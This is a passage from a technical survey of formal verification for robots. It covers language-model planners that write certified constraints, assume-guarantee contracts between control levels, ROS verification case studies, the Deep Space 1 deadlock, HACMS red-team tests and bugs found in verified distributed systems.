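They also looked at wrongful rejections, using recordings from a large public collection of robot demonstrations. Fixed rules turned each task's records into a Lean specification, and the checker then tested other recordings of the same task against it. One missing number, the size of a container, had to come from examples. The specification for one task accepted 66.7% of new recordings with three examples and 98.0% with a hundred. Of the 58 rejections they examined, 15 came from corrupt data, 3 from misplaced annotations and 40 from values outside the permitted range.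 The robot had done its task in all 28 of the rejected episodes that had video.

### Simulated benchmarks

| Benchmark | Attempts | LEAP | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, household tasks with objects or goals swapped | 200 | 61.5% with one execution, 95.0% with one replan | Same language model acting directly 48.0%, PyRUA-Lean 87.0% |
| RoboDojo, two-armed manipulation | 420 | 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra acting directly 22.5%, PyRUA-Lean 50.4%, Q0-Preview 68.9%, COAP 70.2% |
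| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks | 2,500 | 90.1% | HexaShell 85.6% |

Fan and colleagues did not rerun the systems they compared with LEAP on RoboDojo and RoboCasa365. They took COAP's figures from its developers and the others from public leaderboards. LEAP's 73.8% on RoboDojo is based on 420 attempts and is uncertain by about four points either way, so its lead over COAP could be due to chance. That figure covers only the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks. *RoboDojo* (2026) also describes 18 real-world tasks.

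On LIBERO-PRO, having the same model write constraints instead of acting directly raised its success rate by 13.5 points. Letting the robot look at the result and plan once more added another 33.5 points and corrected 67 of the 77 failures. Feedback after moving therefore contributed more than LEAP's work before moving, although the direct model could look after every step, while LEAP's first figure comes from a single execution. These results still suggest that checking a motion beforehand will not make feedback unnecessary.

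### The 110 failed episodes on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is the most informative of the three benchmarks, because there LEAP ran only plans with a kernel-checked theorem. For the other two, Fan and colleagues don't state whether estimated plans were allowed. A success rate of 73.8% means 310 successes and 110 failures, which the published percentages distribute like this:

| Kind of task | Episodes | Failures |
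|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new layouts | 120 | 33 |
| Precision | 80 | 17 |
| Long sequences | 80 | 31 |
| Memory | 60 | 5 |
| Open vocabulary | 80 | 24 |

An episode counts as a failure if the robot executes certified motions and the task still goes wrong, or if LEAP abstains because it finds no plan it can certify. The difference matters to somebody standing next to the robot, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many of the 110 failures were of each kind. If all were abstentions, no certified plan failed, but if none were, more than a quarter of the episodes failed even though every motion in them was certified.

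How the failures are distributed across tasks only hints at their causes. Long sequences did worst, as expected if small risks accumulate. If each of five motions succeeds 91% of the time, all five succeed in 62% of episodes, close to the 61.3% observed. That would fit either explanation, because the robot can abstain or drop something at any motion, including the fifth. The 24 failures on open-vocabulary tasks look more like trouble with the instruction than with friction. If the robot misread the instruction, it would produce certified motions towards the wrong goal.

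Sorting the failures into planning and execution failures would take little extra work. *Verify2Act* (2026) tests a learned plan checker on a small physical arm. It counts a failed episode as a planning failure if the plan would have missed the goal even if every skill had worked, and as an execution failure otherwise. For LEAP, the useful number would be the share of certified plans that did what their specification required.

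### PyRUA-Lean checks after moving

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes PyRUA-Lean, a system in which a language model writes short pieces of Python that move the robot, inspect the result and retry if necessary. It uses fewer tokens because the program handles these checks itself instead of calling the language model after every movement. The system doesn't prove anything before the robot moves, and the "Lean" in its name means thrifty, not the proof language.

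Across 700 simulated tasks, this approach raised success from 63.1% to 71.7% compared with the same model calling the same robot functions one at a time. On tasks that both versions solved, it used 65% fewer input tokens. In one episode the robot dropped a moka pot, so a certificate for the original grasp would no longer have helped. The program fitted a plane to the lid to work out how the pot was lying, turned it upright and set it on the burner.

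LEAP's lead over PyRUA-Lean on LIBERO-PRO also depends on the language model. When Fan and colleagues ran both systems with Claude Opus 5.5, LEAP scored 95.0% and PyRUA-Lean scored 87.0%. Si and colleagues had run PyRUA-Lean with GPT-6 Astra and got 94.0%.

A successor without certificates has since scored higher than LEAP on RoboDojo. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) let language models practise tasks, diagnose failures and revise their programs, and report 84.4% on the same 42 tasks. The comparison is loose because LEAP had no practice on the benchmark and the evaluations were separate. Still, a high score does not indicate that motions were verified, so the case for certificates has to rest on something else, such as knowing before the robot moves which motions to refuse.

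### Who checks the specification?

In LEAP, the language model writes all the inequalities. If it omits the requirement that the cup stay upright, the verifier can certify a motion that spills the coffee.

When the solver finds no acceptable plan, the model may gather more observations or revise its intervals and constraints, but it may not change the goal. It therefore can't replace "the cup ends up lifted" with "the gripper ends up lifted" to get a plan accepted. This rule doesn't correct a goal that was wrong from the start, nor does it stop the model from narrowing an interval without evidence. If the model narrowed the cup's mass to between 0.32 and 0.35 kilograms without weighing anything, the 3.5-newton grip would satisfy the friction inequality. LEAP records the evidence for each interval, so a person could discover this afterwards.

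A study of software specifications suggests how often such mistakes occur. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write formal specifications for 581 programming problems and tested the results on known correct and incorrect cases. The best model got 77.8% right. Faulty specifications typically left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. A language model judging the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Newer models probably do better, but a robot's specification has no archive of test cases to reveal the errors they still make.

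Another approach is to translate the specification back into English. In Amster, Baker and colleagues' *claimcheck* (2026), one model describes a formal statement without seeing the original request, and a second compares the description with the request. For the cup, the first model might write "the gripper ends at least 10 centimetres above the table", which makes it easy to notice that the specification leaves out the cup. On mathematical statements in Lean, the method accepted about 87% of the faithful ones, compared with about 70% for a single model that saw both texts and a checklist. But it caught only 88.4% of the defective ones, compared with 95.9% for the single model. The single model may therefore suit a robot better, since a needless rejection wastes time but a defective specification can lead to a broken cup or an injured finger.

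A translation that seems faithful can also contain contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a Lean statement about a mathematical function that passed this kind of review although its assumptions could not all be true together. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof established nothing. The project now replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and flags the statement if it can still be proved.

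In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong et al., 2026), the language model can only name objects and fill in a few bounded settings, and it writes no constraints. Engineers' templates generate and check the motion, so the robot is limited to the kinds of motion that have a template.

### Certificates for arms and grasps

The closest relative of LEAP checks the whole arm against obstacles. Long, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*, divide the possible joint positions of a Unitree G1 humanoid's arm into a grid and calculate once, in 50 minutes, which parts of the surrounding space the arm occupies in each cell. For a new task, the software marks cells as unsafe or as goals and searches for a path that satisfies

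G ¬unsafe ∧ F goal

Marking takes about 10 milliseconds and the search takes about 100. Here engineers fix the form of the requirement, and only the labels change. The software enlarges every obstacle by 1 centimetre to allow for error in the hand's position. The proof then applies to the real robot if the vision system reports the obstacles correctly and the hand stays within 1 centimetre of its commanded position. The 1 centimetre comes from measurements, and the error could be larger with a heavier load or a worn joint.

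The robot grasped an object, pressed a lift button and picked a berry, once each. Three successes in three attempts are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that failed a third of the time would still succeed in all three about 30% of the time. The certificate shows that the hand can reach the berry without hitting a branch, but it doesn't cover whether the fingers will hold the berry, which is the kind of question LEAP's friction inequality addresses.

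*Planning to Stop* (2026) certifies finite motion programs that end with the robot at rest at its goal. It includes a braking manoeuvre for aborting safely, but the robot reaches its goal only if it completes the planned stop. As with LEAP, the guarantee holds only if the bounds on the scene are correct and the controller carries out what the certificate describes.

Where friction is the main uncertainty, a certificate can state a probability. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses a pessimistic friction value, the average of the worst cases in an assumed distribution. If friction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and the required confidence is 90%, the worst tenth runs from 0.2 to 0.26 and the value is 0.23. A grasp that resists small forces and torques in every direction at this value has at least a 90% probability of resisting them at the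 actual friction. In simulation, the paper's controller lifted 46 of 50 objects. It rechecks the grasp while the hand is closing and holding, and in one example it stopped before the lift because it could no longer keep the certificate valid.

*FIRMGrasp* (2026) compares motions with and without a certificate, a test that is missing for LEAP. All 51 simulated grasps passed an ordinary check at normal friction, and 27 also passed a stricter, pessimistic check. At a friction coefficient of 0.7, the two groups held equally well. At 0.2, the worst value tested, those 27 grasps held 70% of the time and the other 24 held 25% of the time.

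## Joining the guarantees of separate levels in one robot

Even if an engineer has model-checked the corridor robot's goal-selecting program, synthesised its strategy for the corridor and proved its braking controller safe, the robot as a whole still isn't verified. Each result depends on assumptions, some of them about the other levels. For instance, the strategy's guarantee holds only if the robot can stop before it enters an occupied cell.

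### The rule for joining two results

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the usual way to join such results. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

for the claim that every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The simplest rule joins two components:

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

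Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means that the two components run together, and "true" means that no assumption is needed. If M₁ is the strategy for the corridor and M₂ is the braking controller, A could be "the robot stops within 0.41 metres". *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "bridge formula" for a formula that is one component's guarantee and the other's assumption. Different people can verify the two components with different tools, provided that A means the same thing in both proofs.

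*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for communicating programs, a rule of this kind never leads to a false conclusion, and that a suitable A exists whenever the combined system satisfies P. The existence proof uses M₂ itself as A, so it doesn't provide the much shorter assumption an engineer wants.

For a robot with three levels, the rule applies twice. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the assumptions of the motor, tactical and strategic levels and G₁, G₂ and G₃ their guarantees, so that each A implies the matching G. Let E₂ and E₃ be whatever the upper two levels also need from the surroundings. If

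(G₁ ∧ E₂) ⇒ A₂ and (G₂ ∧ E₃) ⇒ A₃

then

(A₁ ∧ E₂ ∧ E₃) ⇒ G₃

The assumptions accumulate on the way up, so a guarantee about the choice of goals can end up depending on the tyres.

### Two guarantees that excuse each other

The rule doesn't allow circular assumptions. Suppose the motor level guarantees that the robot stops within 0.41 metres, as long as the tactical level never commands more than 1 metre a second. The tactical level guarantees that it never commands more than this, as long as every stop takes at most 0.41 metres. If the tactical level commands 2 metres a second and the robot then needs more than a metre to stop, both guarantees fail. Yet neither level has broken its contract, because the assumption in each contract was false.

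When two levels rely on each other's guarantees, the usual way to avoid circular reasoning is to require each level to keep its guarantee at the next step if the other has kept its own up to now. If both guarantees hold at the start, neither can be the first to fail, so both hold forever. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic* (2013) uses a similar induction for robot controllers that rely on each other. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces induction over time to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981.

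This simple induction does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If the robot will eventually move provided that the person does, and vice versa, both can stand in the corridor forever without breaking the agreement at any moment.

### A wet floor in the corridor

The corridor robot could have these contracts:

| Level | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², and the program decides at least every 0.1 s | From 1 m/s, the robot stops within 0.41 m |
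| Tactical | The robot stops within 0.41 m, and the person's position is correct | The robot never enters an occupied cell, and within 5 minutes it reports that it has delivered the coffee or given up |
| Strategic | Every delivery ends with such a report within 5 minutes | The robot reaches the charger before its battery is empty |

The 0.41 metres come from Mitsch and colleagues' theorem about fixed obstacles. The tactical level applies the remedy from the corridor game by counting a 0.41-metre strip in front of cell 2 as part of the cell.

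Now somebody mops the floor, and the brakes deliver only 1 metre per second squared. The same formula gives

1²/(2 × 1) + (1/1 + 1)(1 × 0.1²/2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5 + 0.21 = 0.71 metres

If the person steps into cell 2 when the robot is 41 centimetres away, the robot enters the occupied cell at about 0.4 metres a second, even if it brakes at once. All three proofs are correct, but the motor level's assumption is false, so its guarantee no longer follows, and neither do the higher-level guarantees that rely on it.

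A monitor can detect this by comparing how much the robot slows with the braking command. The robot should lose at least 0.2 metres per second of speed in a tenth of a second of full braking, but on the wet floor it loses only 0.1. If the wheels lock and slide, the wheel sensors wrongly show a very quick stop, so the monitor needs an accelerometer or successive laser scans. The monitor also can't detect the problem until the robot brakes, which may be too late. The robot could test its brakes for a tenth of a second whenever it enters a corridor, but this would miss a puddle further along.

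When the monitor raises the alarm, the motor level should brake, but no guarantee covers that stop. Afterwards, it can replace the 2 in the formula with 1 without a new proof. The tactical level can then either widen the strip to 0.71 metres or limit the speed to 0.7 metres a second, so that the robot again stops within 0.41 metres.

Slowing down causes trouble at the strategic level. Suppose the longest route is 240 metres and the robot gives up after waiting for a minute in total. At 1 metre a second, every delivery ends within 5 minutes, but at 0.7 metres a second, a delivery can take nearly 7 minutes. The strategic level must now send the robot to charge earlier or refuse long deliveries. The repair at one level has broken an assumption at another, so the whole chain needs checking again. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) proposes jointly designing the planner,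 the tracking controller below it and the time between planner updates, with a contract for each layer.

Contracts can also use probabilities instead of hard limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the example of a care robot with three layers, each of which keeps its guarantee with some probability if its assumption holds. Three layers at 99% each would give about 97% overall, but only if each figure is the probability given that the earlier guarantees held. A wet floor can make braking less effective and cause reflections that interfere with the camera, so figures measured separately on a dry floor would be misleading.

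### What a component owes its neighbours

Assumptions also run downwards, because a lower component may rely on reasonable commands from above. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, calculate what this means for a component that somebody has yet to build. Given the system's assumption and the neighbours' guarantees, the new component must ensure

(the system's guarantee) ∧ (every neighbour's assumption)

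They call the resulting contract the quotient. It is the most permissive requirement that still makes the whole system correct.

The idea was tested on a simulated warehouse robot that had to reach a dock while keeping 40 centimetres from a worker who crossed its path. A language model had to supply the component that sets speed and turning. It failed to write an acceptable one, so it chose from a set of 384 designs. Twelve designs met the requirement derived from the quotient, and all were safe even with the neighbouring components at the limits of their contracts. When the requirement stated only the mission and treated the neighbouring components' reports as exact, 112 designs met it, but 88 of those were unsafe at the same limits.

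One of the 88 designs kept the worker safe in all 30 ordinary test episodes. When Damera and colleagues searched for difficult conditions that still satisfied every contract, the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 episodes, once to within 14 centimetres. The neighbouring components had met their guarantees, but their contracts allow the worker's reported position to be up to 0.4 seconds old and 30 centimetres off, and the design left too little margin for that.

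In another case, a controller violated an assumption of the localisation software, which guarantees an accurate position at rest only if the robot turned at no more than 1 radian per second just before stopping. The controller turned the robot at 1.2 radians per second and still passed every test that checked only the mission. In all nine simulated runs, the robot reported a successful docking while it stood 26 centimetres from the dock. The derived requirement includes the turning limit, so it rejects this controller.

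The list of assumptions may matter more than the formulas. The language model also chose a safe design when it received the neighbours' limits in plain English, though it made only one selection. The limits came partly from measurements, and four of them had to change during calibration.

### One simulated Mars rover, four methods

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) applied different verification methods to different parts of one robot. They gave a simulated Curiosity a Gwendolen program for patrolling waypoints and avoiding radiation and wind. NASA's ground team makes most of the real rover's decisions, and a signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars.

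| Part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making program | Model checking with AJPF | Whenever it orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes that it is there |
| Response to the surroundings | Proof about a model in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier | The rover takes no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready, and it is never at waypoint B when radiation there is too high |
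| Messages to wheels, arm and mast | Model checking of a separate model of the messages | Each order starts on the right module and eventually gets a result |
| Wind and radiation readings | Run-time monitors | The monitors check that readings are never negative and that low ones count as "fine", as the Dafny model assumes |

The first three rows are proofs, one about the program and two about hand-made models. The driving ran in the simulator without proof, and the study did not model the battery.

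The monitors were the main connection between these results, since they compared the Dafny model's assumptions with readings from the running system. No rule combined the proofs into a statement about the whole rover, and nothing established that the Dafny model makes the same decisions as the Gwendolen program. Cardoso and colleagues left linking the results for future work.

### Contracts for the Robot Operating System

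Several of the same researchers then developed a language for such links. The software of a robot that uses the Robot Operating System (ROS) consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) gives each node a contract, which states an assumption and a guarantee in first-order logic. The main rule covers a sequence of nodes. If each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption, then whenever the first assumption holds, the last guarantee eventually holds. Other rules cover branches and joins. They exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle.

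Their main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and has to leave if radiation is high. It has four nodes, and the evidence for them varies:

- Localisation should output a single position. The researchers reviewed the code.
- Navigation should report arrival when the rover has reached its target. They ran 47 simulated drives.
- The radiation sensor node should sort readings into green, orange and red. They proved this by hand for a short program.
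- The decision-making program should inspect each waypoint and turn back in danger. They model-checked it with AJPF.

The navigation test shows how much can be lost when guarantees are joined this way. The rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average, and 43 centimetres away in the worst case. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that the node meets its contract because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres, but the worst drive was well outside this. They also report a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which cannot be right, because a single result of 43 centimetres among 47 results implies a standard deviation of at least 3 centimetres.

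None of this affected the join, because the decision-making program's contract assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green, which is true by definition. An engineer who needs the rover to be within 25 centimetres of each waypoint would have to add that requirement to the assumption, and the join would then fail until somebody improved the navigation.

The model checking exposed a similar gap. The program could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the first version of a requirement by inspecting waypoint 5, because the "inspect" action doesn't name a waypoint. The researchers added a version based on the program's beliefs about what it has inspected.

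People apply the joining rules by hand, and the link between each contract and its evidence is informal. A proof and a code review therefore count equally in the final derivation. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, discusses attaching a measure of confidence to each component.

A tool called VANDA generates run-time monitors from the contracts, and these monitors barely slowed the rover in 30 simulated runs. But they check only guarantees. In the wet corridor, VANDA would report that the motor level had failed to stop within 0.41 metres, but only after the robot had entered the occupied cell. The report would also point to the motor software, even though it had done what its contract required. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that an unmet assumption can cause a broken guarantee, and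 suggest monitoring assumptions about the surroundings as future work.

Building up from the parts also limits what one can derive. For another rover, their rules showed that it recharges fully when required. An earlier project that started from the system's requirements had proved the more useful property that the rover never runs out of battery.

### Safe-ROS: a separate program that can stop the robot

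Verifying one safety function may be easier than joining guarantees for the entire robot. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) leave the navigation software unverified and add a small Gwendolen program that can stop the robot. They require an inspection robot in a nuclear facility to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

The program has a single rule. When it receives the perception "too close", it sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". A second component then replaces the navigation software's speed commands with zero. AJPF verified

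G (B too_close ⇒ F B stopped)

and Dafny verified a model of the second component. While a stop request is in force, it outputs zero speed, and otherwise it passes commands on unchanged.

The AJPF property is much weaker than the requirement. It replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because, as Benjumea and colleagues point out, AJPF can't express deadlines. The program adds "stopped" when it has sent the signal, without measuring whether the robot has stopped. The published extract of the test environment supplies only the perception "stopped" and never "too close". If the full version does the same, the formula is true because its left-hand side is never true.

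Neither proof connects the 5 centimetres to the robot's speed and brakes. If the corridor robot used this rule and braked without delay at 2 metres per second squared, it could stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds below about 0.45 metres per second, or 0.32 on the wet floor. A contract for the motor level would have to include such a speed limit.

Benjumea and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a physical AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot, in a laboratory where they moved obstacles into its path. They report that the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but they don't say how many times this happened. In these trials, the safety program shared the laser scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. The final version is meant to use separate hardware. They also note that stopping may leave the robot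 in a hazardous place and that they have no guarantee for the system as a whole.

### Safety arguments that follow the evidence

Regulators usually want an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Unlike a contract calculus, an assurance case can include proofs, tests and reviews without translating them into one logic. But it goes out of date when the robot or its model changes.

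*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that updates part of the assurance argument automatically. Whenever an engineer saves a requirements file, the tool runs PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and regenerates the claims with the new results. The paper's example is a nuclear inspection robot that slows down at a warning level of radiation and halts at a critical one. A different model checker showed that the robot's safety controller never gets stuck, but people still have to link that result to the argument by hand.

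An automatic update preserves mistakes in the formulas. One claim in the example is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode. The formula requires, with probability 1,

F (warning ∧ slower_mode)

which means only that the two coincide at some point. A robot that slowed down for one warning and ignored the next could pass. The intended requirement is closer to G (warning ⇒ F slower_mode).

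The design also includes run-time monitors that would reopen a claim when its assumption fails. In the wet corridor, they would reopen the claim "stops within 0.41 metres", and engineers could trace which other claims depend on it. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before deployment, and no robot has run the example.

### What a complete chain would contain

A full chain from the choice of goals to the timing of the hardware would need at least these artefacts:

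| Artefact | Published example |
|---|---|
| Requirements in logic that people can review | On a physical robot: Yang, Raman and colleagues' Safety Chip |
| Goal-selecting program checked for the inputs it can receive | For a program that also ran on physical test satellites: Dennis and colleagues, with some inputs left out of each check |
| Plan checker that is itself proved correct | As software: Abdulaziz and Lammich. No robot found that uses it |
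| Proof that symbols such as "corridor clear" match the world | None found |
| Certified motion for a plan step | On a physical arm: Long and colleagues |
| Machine-checked proof that the guarantees of all three levels fit together | None found. The nearest is Luckcuck and colleagues' derivation by hand for a simulated rover |
| Monitors for assumptions about the surroundings | On a physical robot: VeriPhy, though it can miss failed brakes |
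| Assurance case that reopens claims during operation | Design only: Abeywickrama and colleagues |
| Safety proof that extends to machine code | On a physical robot: VeriPhy |
| Verified sensor and motor drivers | Not in VeriPhy, where the robot's builder writes them in an ordinary language |
| Verified operating-system kernel that protects the monitor's memory | Such kernels exist, but VeriPhy's proofs don't include one |
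| Proved upper limit on the time between decisions | Not in VeriPhy's trials, which used the slowest cycle observed |

The two entries marked "none found" are related. AJPF's results describe a program's beliefs, those for a synthesised strategy describe cells on a map, and KeYmaera X's describe distances and speeds. Joining them for the corridor robot would require proving that nobody is in cell 2 whenever the program believes it is clear, and that the robot is outside the 41-centimetre strip whenever the strategy places it outside. Both statements depend on what the sensors report.

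## What happened when verified systems were deployed

Most proofs and trials so far come from the people who built the systems, on tasks they chose. Deployment adds unchecked code, untested timing and sometimes an opponent. The records of deployed systems can show where faults got in, but they are too uneven to show how often robots in general fail.

### Two tasks waiting for each other in deep space

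In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched seven months earlier. One part of the program made plans, a second diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this as the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. Their group at NASA's Ames Research Center had model-checked part of the Executive in 1997.

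For that check, they translated about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand into a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. The model covered the locks that keep tasks on board from interfering with each other. If one task needs the camera on, it locks that condition so that another task can't turn the camera off. If the camera fails anyway, a background program should interrupt every task that depends on it:

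G (condition_broken ⇒ F tasks_informed)

A second requirement was that every task release its locks before it ends. SPIN checked each version of the model, which typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in at most 20 seconds. The check exposed five errors. Three violated the first requirement, one violated the second, and one only made some code run twice. The first four were concurrency errors, which appear only when parallel tasks interrupt each other at particular moments. The developers thought testing would probably have missed them. The modelling took 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week.

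In flight, the Remote Agent worked for about 20 hours and achieved 70% of the experiment's objectives. Then the ground team noticed that it hadn't carried out a command. The Executive had stopped, although the rest of the spacecraft was working normally.

The fault involved two tasks, here A and B. A waits for event 1, which B signals, and then signals event 2, which B waits for. Event 1 has a counter that goes up with every signal. Before A goes to sleep, it compares the counter with the last value it saw, so that it doesn't sleep through a signal that came while it was busy. Suppose both numbers are 7:

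1. A compares the numbers, finds them equal and decides to sleep until the next event 1.
2. Before A falls asleep, the processor switches to B, which signals event 1. The counter goes up to 8. The signal wakes every task that is sleeping, but A isn't asleep yet.
3. B now needs event 2 and goes to sleep until A signals it.
4. A continues from where it left off. It doesn't repeat the comparison, so it goes to sleep.
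5. Each task is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send.

Programmers call this a deadlock. The remedy is to have the task make the comparison and go to sleep in a single step that no other task can interrupt. In 1997, SPIN had found the same mistake in the background program that monitors the locks, and Havelund and colleagues had suggested this remedy.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why nobody caught the second instance of the error. They had set out to evaluate model checking, not to validate the spacecraft, and the faulty code was written after their check. More than 300 hours of testing on a system-level testbed didn't expose the error either. If the deadlock were as likely in space as on the ground, a rate above one per 100 hours would be implausible after those tests, and even at that rate the chance of a deadlock within 20 hours would be only about 18%. The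 timing was probably different in space, and they report that nobody had anticipated the conditions in flight.

The weekend after the failure, they tried to find the error themselves, knowing only that it involved communication between a planning process and the Executive. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the rest modelled that code without a hint about where the error might be. By Sunday morning, their tool had reproduced the in-flight deadlock. The search was not entirely blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. Once they suspected the right lines, the model took about two hours to write.

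The mission team had meanwhile found the cause from the spacecraft's data and completed the other 30% of the objectives in a six-hour run. The team also wrote a patch, but it was not sent because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to happen again.

The deadlock is an example of the circular "eventually" from the last section, because each task would have sent its signal if the other had sent its own. The corridor robot could fail in the same way if its tactical program waited for a report from the motor level while the motor level waited for the next command.

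### A quadcopter and a helicopter under attack

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as functional correctness plus appropriate safety and security properties. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an account by three people who each managed the programme at some stage.

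Professional attackers, known as a red team, tested the vehicles at intervals. They had six weeks each time, with the source code and design documents in front of them:

| Stage | Software | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Unrestricted access to the vehicles | It took over the quadcopter in flight and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Phase 1 | Quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | Wireless access only | It found no way in |
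| Phase 2 | Quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, with critical code kept apart from an unverified Linux system | Wireless access, and full control of the Linux system | It found no way in from outside and no way out of the Linux system |

Researchers proved three main properties of the phase 1 quadcopter. The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks that corrupt a program's memory. It drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

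In phase 2, the separation depended on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code, and the proof has about 480,000 lines. Design and programming took 2 person-years, and the proof took 11 more. In one test, the red team attacked from inside the Linux system while the quadcopter was in the air. The attack destroyed a camera application but did not affect any function needed for flight. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling when the new software was running.

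Six weeks without a break-in are good evidence, but only about the attacks this team tried. The proofs rule out whole classes of attack if the hardware works correctly and the attacker has no physical access to the vehicle. In phase 3, the programme also considered attacks by insiders. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

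HACMS verified the integrity of the software, meaning that outsiders can't alter it or give it orders, but not whether an order is sensible. The third property even requires the quadcopter to follow an order to fly into a hillside, as long as the order has valid credentials. The closest HACMS came to checking a decision was the geofence, a verified component that overrides any behaviour that would take the helicopter out of its permitted area. The geofence doesn't check whether a route inside that area is sensible.

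The same separation could protect the corridor robot's run-time monitor from malware in the camera software, but it could not stop that malware from falsely reporting that the corridor is clear. The quadcopter could fly without its camera application, but a robot that relies on a camera to detect people needs that camera's software to report correctly.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

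Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in software that already had machine-checked proofs. They chose three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. For more than eight months, they read the code and tested it, for instance by simulating faults in the network and the file system. They found 16 bugs:

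| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The program expected each request to arrive in one piece, and a partial request crashed the server |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition that had just been tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed, even if it asserted something false |
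| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is the best evidence in the study that verification works. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 protocol bugs in a single year of bug reports. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and had their bugs counted differently. But they also give a reason to expect a difference: a verified component can violate its verified properties only if a mistake in the code coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the tools, while a single mistake in the connecting code is enough to cause a bug.

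The second specification bug was that IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to ignore duplicate requests, which most applications need them to do. The servers ignored duplicates anyway, so the gap didn't show when the program ran. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers had known about the omission and disagreed that it was a bug. They held that the application could deal with duplicates, so they added a comment to the code.

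*The HACMS program* describes a similar case involving CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. When researchers tested C compilers with random programs, the bugs they found in CompCert were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. The verified middle part had none of the errors they found in every other compiler they tested.

Robots probably have bugs in the same places, since they also have hand-written code between the verified program and the outside world, such as the sensor drivers that VeriPhy's proofs leave out. The proportions probably don't carry over, because 16 bugs in three prototypes are too few to generalise from and servers don't control physical equipment such as brakes. The study by Fonseca and colleagues also excluded bugs in operating systems and hardware, so it is no evidence that those are harmless. Wrong assumptions about floors and people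 may well cause a larger share of failures in robots than wrong assumptions about the network do in servers, but establishing that would require a comparable count for robots.

Engineers can already use the study's method of deliberately breaking a program to see whether verification then fails. This might have exposed a gap in the verification of Safe-ROS. The published extract suggests that its test environment never supplies the perception "too close". If so, an engineer could delete the program's only rule and AJPF would still accept the program.

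Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of tests for the connecting code, the specifications and the tools, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The parts that contained the bugs typically total only a few hundred lines, so testing them thoroughly takes much less work than testing the whole system. For a robot, a similar test would place objects at known distances and compare those distances with the drivers' readings. This would catch the driver that multiplies every distance by ten.

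### What researchers verify, and on which robots

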